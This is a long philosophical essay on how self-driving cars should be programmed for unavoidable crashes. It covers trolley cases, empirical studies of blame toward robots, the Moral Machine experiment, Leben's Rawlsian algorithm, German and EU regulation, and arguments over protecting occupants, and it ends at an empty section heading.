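The charge of being a monster fits the indifferent designer, if it fits anyone. She knows that her cars will kill five people where another setting would have killed one, and she leaves the setting alone to avoid another meeting. But her character would be no better if the cars had come with the minimising rule installed and she had left that alone for the same reason. More people would live, and she would deserve no credit for it. So the charge fits her because of her indifference and has little to do with which rule she chose.

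A designer who believes in constraints might refuse to program the car in version B to swerve into the bystander, knowing that five people will die as a result. She would gladly save them in any way that did not involve killing someone who was safe, and she can tell their families so. She may be wrong, but she does not meet two of the three conditions for calling her a monster. If the charge applied to her, it would also apply to many other people. By 2008 Thomson thought that a bystander at the switch may not turn the trolley, and in the survey of 42 countries nearly a fifth of respondents would not sacrifice the one.

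A defender of the charge could answer that the programmer cares more about keeping her own hands clean than about five lives. That would be a vice, and some people who talk about moral constraints may have it. To test for it, suppose she could stop a rival company from selling cars that swerve into bystanders, though she would have no part in the deaths. If she objects to those cars too, she is concerned about the bystanders rather than her own part in killing them.

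Derek Leben, who wrote *Ethics for Robots*, would sometimes let more people die on principle. He proposes that a car should compare the worst outcome for anyone in each possible crash and choose the crash in which that outcome is least bad. If staying on course gave five pedestrians each an 80% chance of dying, and swerving gave the occupant a 90% chance, his rule would apparently keep the car on course, with 4 expected deaths instead of 0.9. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Leben recalled someone joking that if carmakers adopted his theory, he could be responsible for millions of injuries and deaths. He laughed because he did not expect them to adopt it, but part of him was a little afraid. His fear shows that he isn't indifferent to those deaths, even if his rule is badly mistaken.

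The third designer works for a company that promised its buyers protection. In version A she keeps the promise, and the five pedestrians die. Keeping a promise is usually a decent reason to act, but it does not permit anyone to harm people who had no say in the promise. If I promise a friend to get him to the airport whatever happens, I still may not run anyone over on the way. Her defence therefore depends on whether the company was permitted to promise that protection. If it was, she is like a bodyguard doing her job; otherwise she has at best a weak excuse, and a weaker one if she helped to write the advertisement.

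It also matters how much harm the promise spares the buyer. A designer who lets five people die to save the occupant's life can at least cite that life in her defense, but if she lets them die to spare the occupant a broken wrist, she has almost no defense, and keeping her word begins to look like a pretext. The charge against her therefore gets stronger as the occupant's stake gets smaller, and the phrase "letting more people die" leaves out that stake.

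### The monster who saves the greater number

People also use the word "monster" against the other side. In *The problem with the trolley problem*, Beard points out that we expect a trolley driver to struggle with his choice and to be haunted by it for years. If the driver turned the trolley, killed one man instead of five, climbed out of the wreckage announcing that he had done the right thing and got on with his life, Beard says we would think he was "some kind of monster". Moral philosophy also has Robert Nozick's utility monster, which came up in Carroll's interview. It gets so much happiness from whatever it receives that utilitarianism would require everyone else to make sacrifices for it.

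Beard's driver lacks what the British philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees it regrets the death, but the driver's regret is different because he killed the child, and he will want to make amends even though nothing could be enough. His friends will tell him, rightly, that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

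Agent-regret does not require fault, so a person can feel it without admitting that she did anything wrong. It is therefore a natural response to a harm trade-off, in which somebody suffers whatever one does. A designer who installed the minimising rule has reason to feel it about the bystander in version B, who was safe until the car swerved, and one who refused to install the rule has reason to feel it about the five.

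Extending agent-regret from the lorry driver to a designer raises two difficulties. The first is that the lorry driver had bad luck, whereas the designer expected somebody to die. But Williams did not restrict agent-regret to accidents, and a person can regret what she did to someone while believing that she should do it again. The second is that the designer is more distant from the death, since she was one of perhaps hundreds of people who worked on the software and the crash came years later.

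Goetze describes a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it and may not be to blame, yet we expect them to apologise, check whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents. Goetze thinks computing professionals have a similar duty to take responsibility for the systems they build. If he is right, a designer who reads about a death in one of her cars as if it were any other news item has failed to understand something about her role, whether or not she was at fault.

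It would be too much, however, to expect a designer to be haunted by every crash. Officials who approve a vaccine may know that it will kill one person in a million. We expect them to investigate each death, see that the family is compensated and ask whether the vaccination schedule should change, but not to lie awake over it. A designer's regret could reasonably take the same form. These actions are also easier to check than feelings, which matters because a designer could feel terrible about every crash and still leave an indefensible rule in place.

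The car itself will feel nothing, but Beard thinks it is too quick to liken it to a driver who goes back to work without a qualm, because AI systems can go on learning from their mistakes. That learning can protect future pedestrians, but it does nothing for the family of one the car has already hit, and any apology owed to them will have to come from a person.

### Whom people blame

If the monster charge were common sense, one would expect people to condemn a machine that lets several die when it could have killed one instead. In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues published two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, that come close to testing this. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot is standing at a switch that would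 send it onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner. Participants read what the repairman or the robot did, said whether it was morally wrong, and rated how much blame he or it deserved. Scheutz and Malle give these results for the second experiment:

| | Called it morally wrong | Average blame (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman sacrifices the one | 49% | 60 |
| Repairman does nothing | 15% | 12 |
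| Robot sacrifices the one | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

People held the robot and the repairman to different standards. Twice as many condemned the robot for doing nothing as condemned the repairman, and far fewer condemned it for killing the one. Defenders of a duty to minimise deaths could take some encouragement from that. But the results give no sign that the public thinks it monstrous to let the four miners die. Seventy percent did not think the robot did wrong by letting them die, and on average people blamed it less for that than for killing one.

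Scheutz and Malle then changed the story so that the single miner's body slows the train, which makes his death the means of saving the other four. They recruited 199 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Of these, 36% thought it was wrong to kill the one miner, and 16% thought it was wrong to do nothing. Average blame was 41.6 for killing him and 21.5 for doing nothing. Participants no longer judged the robot and the repairman differently. The researchers are cautious about the reason, because the new wording also put more stress on saving lives, and some participants in 2015 may have misread the original story. If the result holds up, people's greater willingness to let machines sacrifice someone may not extend to using a person as a means.

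Later studies mostly confirm that people judge robots and humans differently, but they disagree on the size of the difference and sometimes on its direction. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz reported three more studies and described the pattern in stronger terms, writing that people blame robots more for doing nothing than for acting, and blame humans more for acting. The judgements of wrongness in the table fit that description, but the blame scores do not go that far. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found parallel judgements in Japan and the United States. According to a summary in *Robots in the moral loop* (November 2025), the asymmetry shrinks when the robot looks more human.

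Other researchers have found no such difference. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies in which people blamed whoever broke a norm, regardless of whether that was a human or a machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. If the same is true of a car and its designer, a public that blames the car may blame the designer less. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) calls the evidence on blaming machines mixed and strongly dependent on context.

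Context can even reverse the preference for saving the greater number. In the eight experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which had 3,752 participants in total, a robot had to choose whom to rescue after an accident, and doing nothing was not an option. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. A designer who followed this preference would sometimes have to program a machine to let more people die.

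*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, published in July 2025, reports the reaction that most resembles the monster charge. It describes two experiments, one about sacrificing a pedestrian and the other about sacrificing the driver. In the driver experiment, participants reported more guilt, shame and disgust at choices that did not save the greater number. The researchers suggest that people may have seen those choices as selfish, but also call saving the driver understandable. Selfishness is a complaint about character, and it makes more sense against a driver who saves herself than against a designer, who isn't in the car.

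In all the coal-mine experiments, participants judged the agent at the switch, not its programmer. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. If they are right, people would want to know why a designer, who is human, chose her rule, and they might judge the indifferent designer very differently from the believer in constraints, even after identical crashes.

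### The Moral Machine

The largest study of what people want from self-driving cars was the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided what a car with failed brakes should do. Visitors were not asked about blame. Edmond Awad and his colleagues published the results in 2018, after the site had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In a sample question in *SimBench* (2025), the car can carry on and kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a crossing, or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill its passengers, a woman and an elderly couple.

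The researchers varied nine features of these scenes, including the victims' ages, sex and social status and the number of lives at stake. The score for each feature is the difference between two probabilities of being spared (*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, 2025). If visitors spared the larger group 75% of the time and the smaller group 25%, the score for number of lives would be 0.5. Sparing more lives was one of the strongest preferences worldwide, along with sparing humans over pets and the young over the old.

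People in individualistic countries, including the United States, were more inclined to spare the larger group than people elsewhere. If numbers alone decided what a decent person must choose, it would be odd for this preference to vary by country.

Volunteers in the Moral Machine experiment had to choose one of two outcomes. They could not say that both were acceptable, or that anyone who chose the other was wicked. A person can always choose to spare the larger group without thinking less of a friend who doesn't. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Jaques (2019) uses "monster" for the experiment itself, which she thinks is built on the wrong question.

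### Blamed and blameworthy

Even a perfect study of blame would only show whom people blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. In the 1950s many psychiatrists blamed autism on cold mothers, and many parents believed them. A survey at the time could have measured that blame accurately, even though the mothers had done nothing to deserve it.

Moral theories have to start from people's judgements about cases, as Foot's and Thomson's did, and the experiments collect more of them. But judgements used as evidence should not change for irrelevant reasons, and some of these do. Scheutz and Malle asked each participant about both the repairman and the robot. Among those who judged the repairman first, 14% said it was wrong of him to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who judged the robot first, although he had done the same thing in both cases.

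The Moral Machine also measured preferences for sparing fit people over large ones and people of higher status over those of lower status. Beard complains that studies like this merely reproduce social prejudices, and Leben says that a preference for hitting men rather than women is sexism and has no place in a machine. Hardly anyone wants carmakers to program such preferences in, so a defender of the duty to minimise cannot say that the preference for saving more lives is authoritative because millions of people share it. She needs a separate reason to trust that preference and discard the others, and that reason would make the survey largely unnecessary to her case.

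The findings are more useful for testing claims about what everybody thinks. Someone who says that any normal person would be appalled by a machine that let four die to avoid killing one has to explain why 70% of the participants in 2015 did not call it wrong. A carmaker might also want to know how the public will react to a crash, whether or not the reaction is fair. But if Meier and colleagues are right that people blame whoever breaks a norm, people who disagree about which norm binds a designer will also disagree about whether she deserves blame. Someone who thinks designers must minimise deaths will blame the designer whose car lets five pedestrians die, while someone who thinks designers must not steer cars into bystanders will blame the designer whose car kills one. We cannot settle which norm a designer should follow by counting how many people are on each side.

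## The case for designs that respect rights or fairness instead of counting deaths

A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he says no. Everyone Thomson described this case to said that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway, even though killing him would save the other five. Anyone who agrees accepts that it can be wrong to minimize deaths. The designer who will not program a car to steer into the bystander in version B thinks she is in the surgeon's position.

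### Whose life it is

The philosopher Fiona Woollard's best argument, in *The New Trolley Problem*, starts from what it means for a life to belong to someone. She compares a person's body to a laptop. A laptop isn't really mine if other people may use it whenever they like, or if I have to type out strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would hurt me. In the same way, my body is mine only if other people normally may not damage it for their own purposes and I am normally free not to use it to serve them. Woollard treats both protections as strong but not absolute.

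On this view, a designer may not sacrifice the bystander to save more lives, and each of the five pedestrians has the same protection. If one of them had been on the pavement and the bystander in the road, the designer would still have refused to swerve, for the same reason. She can therefore believe that each of the five matters as much as the bystander does, while denying that their need gives her a right to take the bystander's life.

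A critic will reply that the swerve does not use the bystander. The surgeon needs the young man's organs, whereas the car would save the five even if the pavement were empty. But Foot's case of the lethal gas suggests that the constraint must rule out more than using people. Kamm adds the case of a trolley driver who can save the five only by setting off a bomb, a piece of which will kill someone nearby. She thinks the driver must not set it off, even though the death would be a side effect. Yet most people accept turning the trolley onto the one man, whose death is also a side effect. The designer still has to explain why driving onto a pavement is more like setting off the bomb than like turning the trolley.

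### Safe spaces

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, offers an explanation based on where people are standing. In the example, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs and gets clear of the nearer lane. Five follow her too late and end up in front of a self-driving car that cannot stop in time, while the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can hit the five, swerve right into the first runner, or swerve left into the person who waited.

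Swerving left seems the worst choice to Lawlor, and he expects readers to agree. But if the same seven people were on three branches of a railway, somebody who would turn a trolley away from the five would have no obvious reason to rule out either of the other branches. The numbers are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Lawlor's explanation is that the person is on the pavement, where cars are not supposed to drive. He thinks a self-driving car should stay out of such "safe spaces" if entering one would endanger somebody, even when it could save more lives by going in. He extends the protection to the first runner, since she had every right to be in the empty lane.

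Another explanation is that the runners brought the danger on themselves. Lawlor thinks fault matters, but he would not design a car to act on it, because a car cannot tell someone who stepped into the road from someone the wind blew there. Judging fault would not settle every case anyway. Suppose a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and the car can avoid them only by hitting a cyclist in the cycle lane. The passenger and the cyclist are both blameless. Lawlor would have the car brake and stay in its lane, because the motorcyclist was responsible for not endangering her passenger and the car is responsible for keeping out of the cycle lane.

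He also counts the inside of the car as a safe space, because a passenger in a car that is driving legally is somewhere she is allowed to be. His car therefore stays on course in version A as well as version B. But the car also may not mount the pavement to save its occupant, so the rule doesn't give occupants priority.

A case that Lawlor adapts from Nyholm and Smids shows most clearly how his rule can lead to more deaths. A lorry appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger would have a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, there is a 10% chance that it hits a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. Staying on course would lead to 1.8 expected deaths, compared with 0.01 for swerving. Lawlor would still have the car stay on course, because he thinks a 1% risk of death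 is far too large to impose on someone in a safe space. To support this, he imagines that the surgeon could save the five with a procedure that had only a 1% chance of killing the young man, and argues that it would still be wrong to perform it without his consent.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the surgeon would be operating on the young man's body for other people's benefit, which uses him even if he survives. The car would only expose the pedestrian to a risk, and the risk of staying on course is 180 times greater. The constraint is easier to defend in version B, where the bystander is certain to die, than at those odds. Lawlor would allow negligible risks, though he does not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible, and a designer could accept his account of safe spaces while setting the limit higher than he would.

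Woollard, in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, uses a case adapted from Kamm to answer a further doubt, that a constraint can apply to a machine at all. A self-driving car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in its path. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it drives on, it will kill the pedestrian. One person dies either way, so the minimising rule gives no reason to choose either option. Yet it seems clear that the car should stop. Woollard concludes that there must be some constraint on what self-driving cars do to people, although its exact form is unsettled because our existing constraints developed around human agents.

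This case supports the bystander's claim in version B, but it also supports the claim of the five. The hospital car would harm the pedestrian just by carrying on. If so, a car that stays on course and hits five people harms them too, and its designer cannot say that she merely declined to rescue them.

### Driver or bystander

Foot's tram driver will kill someone whatever he does, but the bystander at the switch kills no one if he leaves it alone. In 2008, Thomson changed her mind about the bystander and gave two arguments that he is not permitted to turn the trolley. Kamm sets out both arguments and disputes them.

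In Thomson's first argument, the switch has a third setting that would send the trolley towards the bystander himself. She thinks he may not turn it onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself, because a person who wants to do a good deed and can make the necessary sacrifice himself should not impose it on someone else. He is not required to die for the five either, so he may leave the switch alone. Without the third setting, he still cannot decently impose on the workman a sacrifice that he would not make himself. Her other argument is that the workman has no duty to give up his life and has not agreed to do so.

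Both arguments appeal to something many people will feel about version B. The designer is at a desk, and under the minimising rule she would save five people by sacrificing someone else's life.

Kamm replies that we may sometimes impose a burden on others that we would not accept voluntarily. A country may draft people who would not volunteer and have no duty to. A passer-by may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, even if she would not have done so if it would bounce towards her instead. Someone with a spare life preserver may throw it to five drowning people instead of one, though she could have kept it if she had needed it herself. Kamm still thinks the bystander may turn the trolley. She adds that the man on the side track may send the trolley back if he can, so he does not have to consent to his own death.

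Of these examples, the draft is most like a rule for a whole fleet of cars, because it exposes everyone to a risk before anyone knows who will suffer. But Kamm notes that perhaps only a government may draft people, so her example supports a law requiring the minimising rule more than it supports a carmaker adopting the rule on its own authority.

Thomson and Kamm disagree about the driver too. Thomson thought the driver must turn the trolley, because nobody may kill five people if he can kill one instead. Kamm objects that this principle would also require him to set off the bomb or tip the heavy man off the bridge. She even doubts that a driver always has to turn. If his brakes failed through no fault of his own, and he says he could not deliberately kill a man to stop an accident, he may not be treating the five unjustly.

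A case in Thomson's earlier paper makes it harder to say what a programmer's position is like. In it, the surgeon's five patients need organs because he carelessly gave them the wrong drug last autumn. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people, and if he operates, he will kill only one. Thomson thought he still must not operate. She suggested that the duty to kill fewer people may apply only when someone is choosing between actions "here and now" that would each kill. The surgeon isn't in that position because he has already given the drug.

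When a programmer writes the crash rule, the car has not yet endangered anyone. Both possible killings are still in the future for her, as they are for the driver. If she reconsiders the rule once the cars are on sale, she is a little more like the surgeon, because her company has already put dangerous cars on the road. But unlike the surgeon, she can still change what the cars will do to people they have not yet encountered.

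### What this does to the monster charge

In version B, a programmer who resembles the driver kills five people instead of one if she leaves the car on course. Foot and Thomson would say that she acts wrongly, while Kamm would allow her to swerve but might not require it. If she resembles the bystander, Thomson's later view, from 2008, is that she must not swerve, and Kamm's is that she may choose. So her refusal is clearly wrong only if she is like the driver and Kamm's doubts about the driver's duty are mistaken. Even then, she would be mistaken about a question on which careful philosophers disagree, which is poor evidence of a monstrous character. If she is like the bystander and Thomson's later view is right, the designer who installs the minimising rule wrongs someone.

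Version A is harder for the designer who refuses. The car is about to run over five people, and the only other person in danger is its occupant. Thomson thought a driver who could steer away and kill only himself would have a duty to do so, since otherwise he would unjustly kill five. The occupant of a self-driving car is not its driver, so she may not have that duty, but she did set the car going for her own purposes. Woollard describes an argument by Antti Kauppinen that users are responsible for the risks their self-driving cars create, so the cars should shift those risks from outsiders onto users. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, whose work Nyholm discusses, similarly find in the early trolley papers a distinction between people involved in a dangerous situation and people outside it.

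A designer who accepts this distinction has a reason to spare the bystander in version B that does not apply to the passenger in version A. She could program the car to swerve into the wall but never onto the pavement. Lawlor would object that the passenger has done nothing wrong, but the five are innocent too. A designer who refuses to swerve in both versions therefore needs a separate defence of her choice in version A, because a constraint against harming uninvolved people does not justify it.

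### Whether the numbers count

So far, both sides have assumed that saving five people is better than saving one when no constraint forbids it. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). He imagined six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. If the drug belonged to David, he could take it without wronging anybody. Taurek argued that if David may prefer his own survival, somebody else may also prefer it and give him the drug. He concluded that there is no general duty to save the five.

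Taurek also denied that five deaths add up to a greater loss than one, because each person loses her own life and nobody suffers all five losses. If he knew none of the six, he would toss a coin to decide whom to save, so that everyone had an even chance.

Derek Parfit replied in "Innumerate Ethics" (1978) that David's permission applies only to him. Perhaps a person may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it does not follow that a third person may save that arm instead of the stranger. Parfit also argued that if we give equal weight to saving each person, we have more reason to save five than one, even though no one suffers all five losses.

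Parfit's reply is especially strong against a programmer, because she has no friend like David among the pedestrians and nothing of her own at stake. Suppose a car has to hit either a group of five or one person, and all six are in the road. One person dies if the car always hits the one, but the expected number of deaths is three if the software tosses a coin.

Taurek was writing about whom to rescue, and he might not recommend a coin toss for decisions about killing. Thomson thought he might tell the trolley driver to toss a coin, but she doubted that anyone would tell the surgeon to. A coin toss is a way to choose among acts that are already permissible, so it can't make it permissible for the surgeon to kill.

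People who dislike adding up lives can still reject deciding by coin toss. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) endorses an argument by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Suppose one stranger is in danger on each side, and you are about to toss a coin. A second stranger then appears on the left. If you still toss the coin, her presence has made no difference to what you do, and she can complain that you have given her life no weight. To answer her complaint, you have to save the two. Because you compare people one at a time, you can justify saving the greater number without claiming that two deaths add up to a larger loss. The argument applies only when everyone stands to lose about as much.

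### Leben's algorithm

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what rules people would agree to if none of them knew what position they would occupy in society. He thought they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible, a policy known as maximin. Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) applies maximin to crashes by having the car pick the manoeuvre that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival.

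Suppose the five pedestrians would each have a 2% chance of surviving if the car stayed on course, and the occupant would have a 1% chance if it swerved:

| | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Occupant's chance of survival | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2% | 100% | 2% | 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 |
| Swerve | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 |

Since 2% is higher than 1%, the car stays on course, which results in almost four more expected deaths than swerving. It would also stay on course if there were a thousand pedestrians, with 980 expected deaths. But if the occupant's chance of survival rose from 1% to 3%, the car would swerve. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes the same sensitivity in a similar example and points out that changing the figures does not change the utilitarian choice. Crash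 statistics are unlikely to be accurate to a single percentage point, so an error in the estimates could decide whether one person dies or five.

The number of people at risk does matter when the lowest chances of survival are equal. In his book, Leben uses a procedure called leximin, which removes one of the tied figures from each option and compares the next lowest. Suppose each pedestrian would have a 1% chance of survival if the car stayed on course, and the occupant would have a 1% chance if it swerved. After removing one 1% figure from each option, the lowest remaining chance would be 1% for staying and 100% for swerving, so the car would swerve.

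Leben acknowledges that his rule can seem perverse. He answers that every moral rule has some unwelcome results if followed consistently, and that his at least does not let benefits to many people outweigh a terrible loss to one. He also expects dramatic dilemmas to be rare. A crash rule's larger effect would come from small adjustments over millions of journeys, such as how far to steer from a cyclist. He predicts that a utilitarian rule would lead to fewer collisions in total but that his might lead to fewer fatal ones, and he suggests testing this by simulation. If he is right about fatal collisions, his rule might do better over the years even by the standard of minimising deaths.

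Keeling argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that we should reject the algorithm. Rawls was concerned with how to distribute basic goods, and survival is plausibly one of them. But a chance of survival is a gamble on that good, and maximin is a strange way to gamble. Keeling relies on the standard assumption in decision theory that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you would accept some small enough chance of C to get A instead of B. For example, most people would cross a quiet road to collect £100, despite a tiny chance of being killed by a car. Someone who cared only about the worst possible outcome would not cross.

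The same difficulty arises in the worked example. Suppose you were equally likely to be any of the six people. Your chance of surviving would be about 18% if the car stayed and about 84% if it swerved. It is hard to believe that a self-interested person would choose the 18%. Leben rejects this reasoning because it lets gains to some people cancel out another person's suffering. But his own method relies on what self-interested people would agree to, so he cannot easily dismiss what they would want.

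Keeling also notes that leximin saves the greater number if the car has complete information. Suppose it were certain that staying would kill all five pedestrians and that swerving would kill only the occupant. The lowest chance of survival would be zero either way. The next lowest would be zero if the car stayed and 100% if it swerved, so it would swerve. In the worked example, the car stays only because there is slight uncertainty about who will die, and it is odd that a difference of one percentage point should lead to four more deaths.

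A designer can care about fairness without adopting maximin. The Technical University of Munich's *Autonomous driving* describes software that assesses how much danger each road user faces and spreads the risk fairly among them. The software's developers drew on 20 ethics recommendations from a group of experts advising the European Commission. This kind of fairness is easier to defend than Leben's rule, because sharing out small risks in everyday traffic does not require letting five people die to save one.

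### What Germany decided

The German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving published twenty rules in 2017. For unavoidable accidents, it prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibited offsetting victims against one another. But it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable. It also held that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

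The commission's report distinguishes ex ante from ex post judgements to explain how a car can reduce the number of injuries without offsetting victims against one another. A general rule that lowers everybody's risk equally may be acceptable, but the same reasoning does not justify choosing to kill an identified person to save others. It is unclear which judgement applies to a programmer, because she writes a general rule that will one day apply to identifiable people.

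The bystander in version B did not help create the danger, so the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people appears to forbid the swerve. The occupant in version A is a less clear case because she is involved in the traffic risk, but the ban on offsetting victims may still protect her. Leben's algorithm could violate the rule on personal features, since his book proposes using people's age and size to estimate how badly a collision would hurt them.

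A court in the commission's own country had already considered a similar question. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. It held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they were likely to die soon anyway. If it is monstrous to refuse to kill a few innocent people to save more, the objection applies to that court as well as to carmakers.

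Germany then amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The law requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm and to put human life above other interests. If a danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The law does not include the commission's bans on offsetting victims and on sacrificing uninvolved people. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the wording does not clearly rule out the minimising rule. A manufacturer that relied on this might still face a constitutional challenge.

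A 2022 European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, which also applies in Germany, similarly bans weighing people by their characteristics. It also prohibits putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of the protection of those outside, which seems to exclude a rule that favors occupants.

Britain chose a more general standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not say whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. A fleet could meet the standard by preventing crashes, however its cars were programmed to behave in version B.

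## The case for cars that protect their occupants

A constraint against harming uninvolved people does not protect the occupant in version A, so anyone who wants her car to stay on course has to explain why her life should come first. Most defenders argue that nobody has a duty to die for strangers, and add that a carmaker owes its customers more than it owes the public. Others argue instead that cars that protect their occupants would save more lives, because more people would buy them.

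### The tunnel

The philosopher Jason Millar devised a case in which one person dies either way, so the minimising rule gives no answer. A self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

If the passenger were driving, she might have a prerogative not to swerve. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen discusses a similar driver, Sherry, who is on her way to try a new lunch place when her well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can hit him or steer into a ravine at the risk of her own life. Kauppinen thinks it is fair for her to bear the danger. She is not to blame for it, but she chose to drive a heavy machine near unprotected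 people when staying at home would have been a small sacrifice. But he leaves open whether she has to steer into the ravine, because that may be more than morality can demand of her.

Kauppinen then supposes that a third party could steer Sherry's car by remote control. He concludes that the third party must send the car into the ravine, because someone with nothing to lose has no prerogative to do otherwise. A programmer is in the same position. If Kauppinen is right, a driver may do things for her own sake that nobody may program a car to do for her. Parfit said much the same about Taurek's David, whose permission to keep the drug did not extend to anyone else.

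One could object that if Sherry may refuse to give up her life, a stranger needs some special reason to take it from her. Kauppinen's reason is that her choice created the danger, so the argument depends heavily on whether merely using a car makes someone responsible in this way. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that it does, on the grounds that a user whose self-driving car crashes was unlucky and did nothing that other users don't do. Kauppinen replies that even if bad luck frees the user from blame, it may still be unfair for an outsider to bear the harm.

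His reply works better for some passengers than others. By his test, people are responsible for a risk only if they took it voluntarily and could reasonably have avoided it. A heart patient on the way to hospital is therefore not responsible, and presumably neither is a child in the back seat. He also thinks a careful adult's responsibility is slight, so ideally she and the sunbather would share the harm. Because the harm must fall on one of them, he considers letting the car choose at random, with odds that reflect the small difference in their responsibility.

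*The Tunnel Problem*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post that a commenter credits to the philosopher Roger Crisp, argues from moral uncertainty. Some people think a human driver who hits the child kills unjustly, while others think she may defend herself. But few would say she does wrong if she swerves and dies, so a driver who wants to minimise her chance of doing wrong should swerve. The post applies the same reasoning to designers and concludes that, other things being equal, their cars should kill the user rather than the child.

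That last step is doubtful. Few people criticise the driver who swerves, because the life she gives up is her own, but a designer would be giving up someone else's. One reader of the post objected that it isn't really self-sacrifice if the car chooses to kill you, and asked what should happen if the passenger were also a child. A designer risks doing wrong whichever way she programs the car so, unlike the driver, she has no morally safe option.

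Crisp also makes an exception for people who deliberately step into the road to make a car swerve. He suggests that if cars cannot tell these people from children who have wandered out, perhaps all cars should keep going in both cases, to deter people from doing this. His argument for sparing the child would then support protecting the passenger instead.

### What a carmaker owes its customers

Even if the passenger's prerogative does not pass to the manufacturer, the manufacturer may have a duty of its own to protect her. Kauppinen accepts that special duties can matter. A parent, for example, might not have to steer a car towards her own child, even if the child had caused the danger. But he assumes that the programmer has no such duty to the user. Customers could dispute that, since they have paid the company and trusted it with their lives. *Why Self-Driving Cars Must NOT Be Programmed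 to Kill* compares the car to an attorney, who acts as the client's agent and must follow the client's directions.

But professionals may favour their clients only within limits. An attorney may defend a client she believes is guilty, but she may not threaten a witness. A bodyguard may pull his client out of a van's path and leave a stranger to be hit, but he may not throw the stranger in front of it. Running over pedestrians seems to fall outside those limits if it counts as harming them, as Woollard's hospital case suggests.

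The carmaker can answer that in version A it will harm somebody whatever it does. In the hospital case, the patient dies of her illness if the car stops for the pedestrian, whereas saving the five means driving a healthy customer into a wall. If a company has to choose whom to kill, a special duty to one of the possible victims might decide the choice. That is plausible in the tunnel, where there is one life on each side, but much harder to believe when there are five on the other side.

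Samuel Scheffler proposed in the 1980s that people have a prerogative to give their own interests more weight than other people's, but only up to some multiple. If a car counted its occupant's life as three, it would hit two pedestrians to save her but swerve to spare five. A car that always protected her, however many people were in the way, would have to give her life unlimited weight. Neither a prerogative nor a duty to customers seems strong enough to justify that.

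John Harris objects to this kind of unlimited priority for occupants. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), a reply to the Moral Machine experiment, he accuses the experiment's researchers of treating popular preferences as permission to program cars to kill people outside to save those inside. In a University of Oxford talk on the same theme, *The moral status of so-called moral machines*, he says that no driver, human or machine, may automatically kill innocent road users whenever the alternative involves "even the slightest risk" to the driver.

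Harris relies on an 1884 English case in which a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murdering a cabin boy for food. The court held that necessity was no defence. Harris argues that, by the same principle, someone who deliberately drove into a bus queue to avoid a greater harm would face a charge of murder or manslaughter.

This counts against a car that swerves into pedestrians to save its occupant. It applies less clearly to a car that brakes and stays in its lane, as in version A and the tunnel, because failing to steer into a wall is not much like killing a cabin boy. The case is also a problem for the minimising rule. Dudley and Stephens could have said that they killed one person to save three. Harris insists that killing an innocent person is no more lawful when it saves other people than when it saves oneself, so he would presumably condemn the swerve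 in version B as well.

### Who agreed to what

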